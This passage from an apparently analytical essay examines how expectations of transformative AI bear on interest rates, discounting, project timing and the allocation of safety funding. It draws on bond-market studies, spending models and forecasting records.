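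American government bonds show neither pattern. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports recent yields of 4.86% on two-year bonds and 5.07% on ten-year bonds. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) gives the thirty-year yield on 23 November as 5.295%. These figures include inflation. Uncertainty about when a one-off doubling would happen would blur the peak it produces, but yields this low and this similar are hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of either path.

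Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in January 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper tested the link between expected growth and real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was statistically significant, but growth expectations explained only a small part of the changes in rates.

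The real yield on ten-year American bonds has since risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026. Even if AI caused the whole rise, it would correspond to about 0.65 percentage points of extra growth with θ at 2, or 2.5 points using the average estimate of Chow and colleagues. Both figures are far smaller than an increase in growth from 2% to 15%.

Rapid growth wouldn't raise interest rates under some conditions. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours', a boom that enriched everyone equally wouldn't make extra income less valuable. The same could be true if new products that people badly wanted kept appearing. Chow and colleagues discuss both cases and note that rates would still rise if investors expected extinction.

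Saving to secure a share of future wealth should push rates higher still. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will eventually replace all human labour and that each household will then control a share of the AI workers proportional to its wealth. Each household therefore saves more to get ahead of the others, but because they all save equally, none gains a larger share and all consume less in the meantime.

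Interest rates rise in the model even though so much saving lowers the return on machines and buildings. Only ownership of such capital counts towards a household's share of the AI workers, so lenders demand a high rate to hold a bond instead. One-year rates reach between 10% and 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe, compared with about 3% without the competition. Households in the model save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme.

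His results without the competition may be more informative. If households expect 30% growth after AI arrives, the model's thirty-year real rate is 5.7% using arrival dates from the forecasting site Metaculus and 7.2% using Ajeya Cotra's. Both are above the actual thirty-year bond yield, even before subtracting inflation from that yield. Evidently, either bond buyers don't share those forecasts or the model leaves out something that holds rates down.

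### Why yields fell around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. According to the paper's July 2026 version, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

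To check whether the decline was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared it with results from 5,000 sets of random dates. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of a decline as large as the real one was about 4%, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days it was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later at the time. The declines in yields came almost entirely around the 17 releases when the predicted date moved earlier, and the result for these releases also held over the longer window. Yields therefore fell when AI progress looked faster, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict.

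The Ramsey rule implies that each release lowered either investors' expectation of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here is one that would make future bond payments worthless, through either extinction or extreme abundance. Over 30 releases, the declines would add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

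The most promising explanation is that bondholders may not expect to share in the boom. The g in the Ramsey rule is then the growth of their consumption. If the economy grows at 11% but their consumption does not grow, the rule gives an interest rate near zero. This is roughly what happens in a second paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the paper, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In a related account by the economist Ricardo Caballero, AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of the gain and bid up the price of safe assets.

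*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) offers some indirect support for an explanation based on distribution. Long-term yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A distributional explanation would predict this pattern if closed models concentrate profits and open ones spread them. But investors may have reacted differently to the two kinds of model for other reasons.

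Another explanation is that faster growth improves the government's finances. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out in a post, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending on programmes such as Medicare, which depends mainly on how many people turn 65. Government debt then becomes safer, so investors accept a lower yield. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. On that estimate, a release would need to add less than 0.02 points to expected growth to explain the observed fall, a far smaller change in beliefs than the Ramsey rule requires.

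However, the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, although it should have fallen if the debt had become noticeably safer. Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

The asset manager PIMCO estimates that about half of the decline came from a fall in the term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for tying up their money. That premium could have fallen because government debt became safer or because demand for safe assets grew. None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise when AI progress disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases contained some good news about what AI would eventually do.

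### Why yields have risen over the longer term

Thirty declines of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered long-term yields by about three percentage points if nothing else had happened. Instead, the thirty-year yield rose from 4.63% in February 2026 to a peak of 5.66% in October, so either other forces were stronger or the effects of separate releases can't simply be added together.

Some investors attribute part of the rise to AI. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks yields may reflect hopes of a productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Strategists at ING put AI's share of the recent rise at about a fifth, mostly through expected growth (The News International, 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). A fifth of the increase between February and October would be 0.2 points, which at θ = 2 implies only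 0.1 points of extra growth.

Others attribute higher government bond yields to borrowing by AI companies. The market analyst Ed Yardeni argues that these companies have sold so many bonds that they have drawn money away from government debt (Fortune, 2026). In his view, the extra supply raised government yields because investors demanded hardly any additional premium on the companies' own bonds. However, Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, finds that weaker housing investment is for now offsetting the upward pressure on rates from data centres.

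The economist Robin Brooks thinks government deficits are the main cause of the rise in long-term yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) notes that AI shares fell sharply in early November on fears of tighter rules for data centres, yet long-term yields hardly moved. If AI companies' borrowing had been driving yields up, the prospect of less construction should have brought them down. His test covers only one week, and it provides little evidence about the effect of growth expectations, since a delay in permits needn't change anyone's view of the economy in 2050.

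Higher rates raise the cost of borrowing to build a dam and lower the present value of its revenue, whatever caused them. If the rise in real rates from 1.6% to 2.91% applied to all fifty years, it would reduce the present value of a fixed revenue by almost a quarter. But the cause affects how much the dam will earn. If rates rose because the economy will grow faster, demand for electricity should grow faster too, and at θ = 2 this would offset about half of the increase in the discount rate. If they rose because of deficits, the owner pays more to borrow and has no reason to expect higher demand.

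## Preparing before the transition and dividing effort across scenarios

As people get richer, a delayed benefit gradually becomes less valuable, but some preparation for advanced AI is worthless if it comes after the transition date. For example, a test of whether an AI system is safe to release does little good after someone has released it. For work like this, the chance of finishing in time matters more than people's future wealth.

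### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose that in every year before the transition, there is the same chance, h, that it will happen. A project that takes T years then finishes in time with probability

e^(−hT)

| Yearly chance of transition | 1-year project | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 78% | 61% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
| 20% | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% |

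If h is 10% a year, a ten-year project is the better choice only if its result is worth about twice as much as a three-year project's. If h is 20%, it has to be worth four times as much. The deadline in effect adds h to the discount rate, even for benefits, such as saved lives, that don't become less valuable with growth.

The deadline also limits how ambitious a project should be. If the value of a project that takes T years is proportional to T^k, its expected value is highest when T = k/h, so doubling h halves the best length. If h is 10% a year, the best length is ten years when value rises in proportion to the time spent (k = 1), and five years when it rises with the square root (k = ½).

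Few forecasters think the yearly chance is constant. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. A constant yearly chance of about 17% would give the same median but only a 1% chance of a wait that long. The simple formula therefore greatly undervalues very long projects for anyone whose forecast has such a long tail.

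Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that at least doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. He gives it a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, so he reckons a new one keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. In a later interview with Wiblin, he kept the median of 2038 but couldn't rule out such AI arriving in nine months.

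### What a smooth takeoff adds

Suppose a safety programme needs ten years of work at today's speed, and the transition comes at the end of year 6. In a sudden takeoff, tools hardly improve before the transition, so the team has done about six years of the work by then and has nothing complete. In a smooth takeoff, tools might start to double the team's speed every year from the end of year 3. The team would then finish about halfway through year 6, a few months before the transition.

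On the smooth path, AI can later speed up programming and analysis, so the team should spend the early years on work that takes calendar time, such as negotiating an agreement or earning officials' trust. But if the takeoff is sudden, a team that postponed its programming will have an agreement without the software to check compliance. Finishing a rough version of the whole system early and improving it later offers some protection in either case.

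Some work may go better after the most capable systems exist but before anyone deploys them widely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety research speeds up greatly at that point, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He supposes that this burst lasts weeks to months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years before deployment.

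Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay, so the pauses he supports are shorter than they would be if he gave weight to future generations. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Before a pause began, laboratories would need tests, trained staff and a way to stop rivals from racing ahead, so much of the benefit would depend on earlier work.

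### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014 when the transition seemed further away, Ord explained why the value of an hour's work can depend heavily on when someone does it. His main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade on a particular danger may find that it was the wrong danger, that others would have dealt with it anyway, or that later tools make the work easy.

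He set four reasons to act early against this.

- Course setting means working out which direction to take. A correction saves more effort if it comes before people have gone far the wrong way.
- Self-improvement, such as training or a better-run organisation, benefits all later work.
- Growth multiplies the effort available. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
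- Serial depth is the number of steps that people must complete one after another, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start.

He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business required a head start of a couple of years at most. He suggested that specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, skills and political influence, because people can redirect them.

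Ord's advice depended on how much time was left. When he gave it, surveys of AI experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending the first decade mostly on building capacity and choosing directions, and later decades on more specific research. That first decade ended in 2024, and his own median is now 12 years away, so by his reasoning the balance should have moved towards direct work.

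How much effort should go into recruitment rather than direct work depends on how fast recruitment builds capacity and how soon the transition is likely to come. Suppose effort put into recruitment grows at an annual rate r, and the transition has a constant annual hazard rate h. Ignoring diminishing returns, the expected value of that effort after t years is e^((r−h)t) times that of direct work now. If r is 20% and h is 10%, recruitment that pays off in five years is worth 1.6 times as much as direct work now. If h is 25%, it is worth about a fifth less. Someone who thinks the transition is probably two or three years away should therefore do very little recruitment that takes years to pay off.

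### How fast to spend a fixed fund

The same question applies to money, and is easier to model there because unspent money can earn interest. Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of charitable giving, built a simple model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. At some unknown date, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Everyone dies unless donors have paid for enough research by then. If they have, humanity survives and they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

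The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the return on investments, and a median and a spread for both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed. With a median date of 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If AGI is probably a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't arrived.

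Even 5% is a low rate for people who may have only ten years, and it is low largely because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier version, where donors cared only about avoiding extinction, they spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions everything they had.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, maximise the chance that AGI goes well, without counting leftover money as a benefit. In their model, a funder buys research and influence over AI developers, both of which raise preparedness. The probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so it barely changes when preparedness is very low or very high and rises steeply in between. The table gives the average share of the fund that Cook and Corlouer would spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

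| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The funder should spend fastest on hard problems when time is short and slowest on them when time is long, because with decades available it can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year. Compared with steady spending of 4%, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms in the medium case with AGI by 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI by 2050.

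Strong diminishing returns keep the best spending rate well below 100%. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling research spending in a given year produces only 1.23 times as much progress. Compared with one normal year, spending ten years' budget in one year would then yield twice the progress, while spreading it over ten years would yield ten times the progress. A funder who waits for certainty about the deadline will therefore waste much of the money in a final rush.

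Advance warning is still valuable in the model. If the funder learns that AGI is six months away and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, the chance of success is 36% higher than without a warning. If it has a year's warning and can spend a fifth of its money, the chance is 56% higher. These gains are more likely in a smooth takeoff, and they require projects that can use the money within months.

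The inputs are mostly guesses. Cook chose them and spent at least five minutes on each of roughly 40, but sometimes only five. He assumed that influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years, which favours neither early purchases nor long delays. He also assumed that this influence becomes much more expensive. The model mostly leaves out safety research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

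Saved money can also be lost. Cook's estimate of the wealth available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, was $32 billion in October 2022. More than half belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. A spending plan that relies on growth of 20% a year also has to allow for such losses.

### What a whole society should spend

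Governments have far more money, and their citizens' own lives are at stake. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives the share of income, s, that people should spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which 1% more spending reduces it. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is around 180. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

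In Jones's full model, half of the 1% risk is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away, since a longer period of spending makes up for spending less each year. These figures give no weight to future generations.

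He then drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, ten million times. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the draws. But it was zero in a third of the draws, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

The result depends mostly on η, which nobody has measured. At the best level of spending in the full model, η is about 0.28, nearly thirty times the cautious value in the short calculation. Even 1% of American GDP is close to $300 billion a year, whereas Cook estimated the total stock of charitable money for AI safety at about $4 billion. Because there are so few trained researchers, the first years of spending hundreds of billions might achieve much less than Jones assumes. His calculation is good evidence that a small risk can justify a large effort, but it can't establish how much the world could usefully spend in 2027.

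### Leverage at different dates

Whether someone can help also depends on when the transition comes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as the expected effect of a person's work if a given date is correct, regardless of how likely that date is.

The leverage of work to prevent AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. That value depends on other dangers, such as a small group seizing power or a war between great powers. Two Forethought researchers each estimated the chances of avoiding each danger and multiplied them together. Their results differ greatly in size but give the same best date.

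| Transition date | Value of the future without a takeover, first researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are low mainly because a very fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figures are low mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to lead in AI by then. On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 30–50% more in 2035 than in 2027. If both dates are equally likely, someone should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 30–50% more in a 2027 transition than in a 2035 one.

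Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well meet that condition. They can start immediately, few others will have time to help, and the risk itself is probably higher. However, it advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If the transition comes in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and new organisations won't have time to grow. If it comes later, funders can build up projects gradually. Forethought also expects a later takeoff to be slower, which would give funders longer to buy the labour of AI systems as able as human researchers.

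Work to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI, is useful only if no takeover happens. Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if the transition comes later, so it tentatively favours planning for 2045.

The numbers are rough. The researchers write that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, and the first researcher's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, although the published figure is 0.14. By December 2026, the earliest scenario leaves only about a year to work in, which rules out most projects by newcomers.

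### Splitting effort

A planner still has to multiply each scenario's leverage by its probability. On the first researcher's estimates, leverage is 0.42 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. If the transition has a 20% chance of coming in 2027 and a 35% chance of coming in 2035, the products are 0.084 and 0.095, so the later date comes out slightly ahead despite its lower leverage.

A large community should rarely put everything into the date with the highest product, because returns diminish. If effort x on a scenario produces x^η units of progress, and w is the probability of the scenario times the value of a unit of progress in it, the best split is

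effort on each scenario ∝ w^(1/(1−η))

If η is 0.3, as Cook and Corlouer assume for research, a scenario with twice the weight of another should get 73% of the effort split between them. If η is 0.5, it should get 80%. One person's choice barely changes the total, so an individual can specialise in the work they do best and the community most lacks.

Ord takes a similar view of how effort is divided overall. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early transition, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time once they account for the deadline the transition sets. People's best option is often several times better than their next best, which usually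 outweighs the value lost to the delay.

### Averaging over growth paths

Benefits that arrive decades from now need a different calculation, because the scenarios disagree about how much a future dollar will matter. On the five growth paths with θ at 2, a unit of income in year 30 is worth 0.30 today if growth stays at 2%, and 0.0017 if growth steps up to 15% in year 10. If both are equally likely, the expected value is

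½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.0017 = 0.15

Nearly all of this value comes from the slow-growth scenario, so a fixed sum in the distant future is worth roughly its slow-growth value times the probability of slow growth. If that probability is 20%, the sum is worth 0.06.

The unit's correct value of 0.15 corresponds to a discount rate of 6.3% a year over thirty years. A common mistake is to average the two discount rates, 4% and about 21% a year, which gives nearly 13% and would make the unit worth only 0.02. If the two paths continued for a century, the rate corresponding to the correct value would fall to 4.7%, because the fast path contributes less and less to the average value. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) showed that this rate approaches the lowest possible one as the horizon gets longer.

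Other economists objected that averaging future values gives the opposite answer. A dollar invested for thirty years grows to about $3 at 4% and to $600 at 21%. The average is about $300, so by this method a benefit in year 30 would have to be about 300 times its cost to be worthwhile. Freeman (2010) proved that averaging future values can lead a planner to reject projects that make people better off. Most of the $300 comes from the path on which people are already 25 times richer and have little use for more money, which averaging present values takes into account.

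This makes the forecast simpler for a dam with fixed revenue. Its owner needs a good estimate of the chance that growth stays slow, but can largely ignore what would happen to the dam in year 30 of an AI boom. Even if cheap new power made the dam worthless on that path, the value of its year-30 revenue would fall by less than 1%. The boom matters more for medical research and work to prevent catastrophes, because their benefits keep their value when people are rich.

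### Projects in stages

Dividing a project into stages can make it worthwhile even when the transition might come too early for the undivided project to be worth starting. Suppose a ten-year programme costs $1 million a year and produces a result worth $15 million, but only if it finishes before the transition. With h at 10%, the expected benefit is $5.5 million. Spending stops if the transition comes first, so the expected cost is $6.3 million, and the programme isn't worth starting. If the programme instead delivers results worth $3 million every two years, the expected benefit rises to $8.6 million.

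Working in stages also lets a team stop early if its approach fails. If there is an even chance that the first two years will show that the approach can't work, being able to stop then reduces the programme's expected cost by about $2.3 million. A team with four years of work left and two years' warning of the transition could also finish in time by doubling its staff, if the work divides easily. In a sudden takeoff there is no such warning, and only the stages already completed are useful.

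Bostrom applies the same idea to the launch of superintelligence. In one version of his model, developers run a new safety test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals the remaining risk. Developers can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk with such tests, but they can recognize a very dangerous system by its repeated failures. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their plans.

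A research funder could adopt a similar rule. For example, it could agree in advance to expand certain projects if METR finds in its next assessment that AI research has sped up again. Deciding this beforehand would save time when the funder has little of it.

### Scenarios that look hopeless

Some people argue that planners should ignore any scenario in which nothing they do now matters. This is correct when choosing between two plans that require the same resources, because a scenario in which both plans have the same result adds equally to their expected value and can't change which is better. Andrews's advice to students to disregard the case in which all skills become worthless relies on this reasoning. It also applies to scenarios in which everything goes well without anyone's help.

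The rule can't be used to decide whether to act at all. Suppose a plan costs $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that action matters, in which case the plan brings $3 million of benefits. Someone who ignores the other 80% sees a good investment, but on average the plan returns only $600,000, less than it costs.

It also matters whether the scenario is hopeless or only difficult. Suppose success follows an S-shaped curve like the one in Cook and Corlouer's model, and a short timeline has a 70% chance and a long one 30%. On the long timeline, a unit of preparation raises the probability of success from 27% to 50%. Weighted by the 30% chance, that adds 6.9 percentage points to the overall probability of success.

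| Chance of success on the short timeline without the extra work | With the extra work | Gain, weighted by the 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2.1 points |
| 12% | 27% | 10.5 points |

Effort should go to the long timeline if the starting chance of success on the short one is 2%, but the short timeline should take priority if that chance is 12%. Few people can tell 2% from 12% with any confidence here, so dismissing the short timeline as hopeless is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

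Cook and Corlouer found that people who expect AGI soon should save their money for the chance that it comes late in only a few cases. In one such case, success is unlikely now but becomes much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes are improbable, and influence either stays affordable or hardly matters. They also found that betting on early AGI makes more sense when influence is hard to replace with research and either loses its value or becomes expensive quickly.

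Dickens's model gives a more extreme result when he applies it to labour. He supposes that the field has 1% of the capacity it needs, that capacity grows 20% a year, and that the median date of AGI is 2050. The best plan is then to only build capacity until 2050, despite a 50% chance that AGI arrives before any research begins. This follows from the assumption that too little research achieves nothing. If partial research helped even slightly, or if early research helped attract new people, some research should start much sooner.

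### How well forecasters have done

All these calculations need probabilities, and the accuracy of recent forecasts offers some evidence about how to set them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical questions, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

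Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November.

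Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. The errors were therefore mainly about AI capability and AI companies' revenue.

Shorter-range forecasts were also more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Predictions for several other tests were fairly close, but the prediction for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

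Many of the misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, those forecasts all turned out too low. He also chose and scored many of the forecasts himself.

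The evidence still justifies a substantial change. Someone who in early 2025 gave rapid progress in capability a 25% chance should now give it 50%, if the results since then were three times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario places two years ahead would take between 2.2 and 2.9 years.

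The same results should change expectations of economic growth much less. Today's productivity figures fit Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario nearly as well as their modest one, which gives little reason to shift probability toward either. Better AI makes rapid growth more likely, but slow adoption and weak links could still hold it back for years.

The forecasting record therefore affects some plans more than others. If it leads someone to raise the yearly chance of transition from 10% to 15%, a five-year safety project's chance of finishing in time falls from 61% to 47%, a relative drop of more than a fifth. If it also leads them to lower the probability of slow growth from 75% to 65%, the value of a dam's fixed revenue in year 30 falls by 13%.
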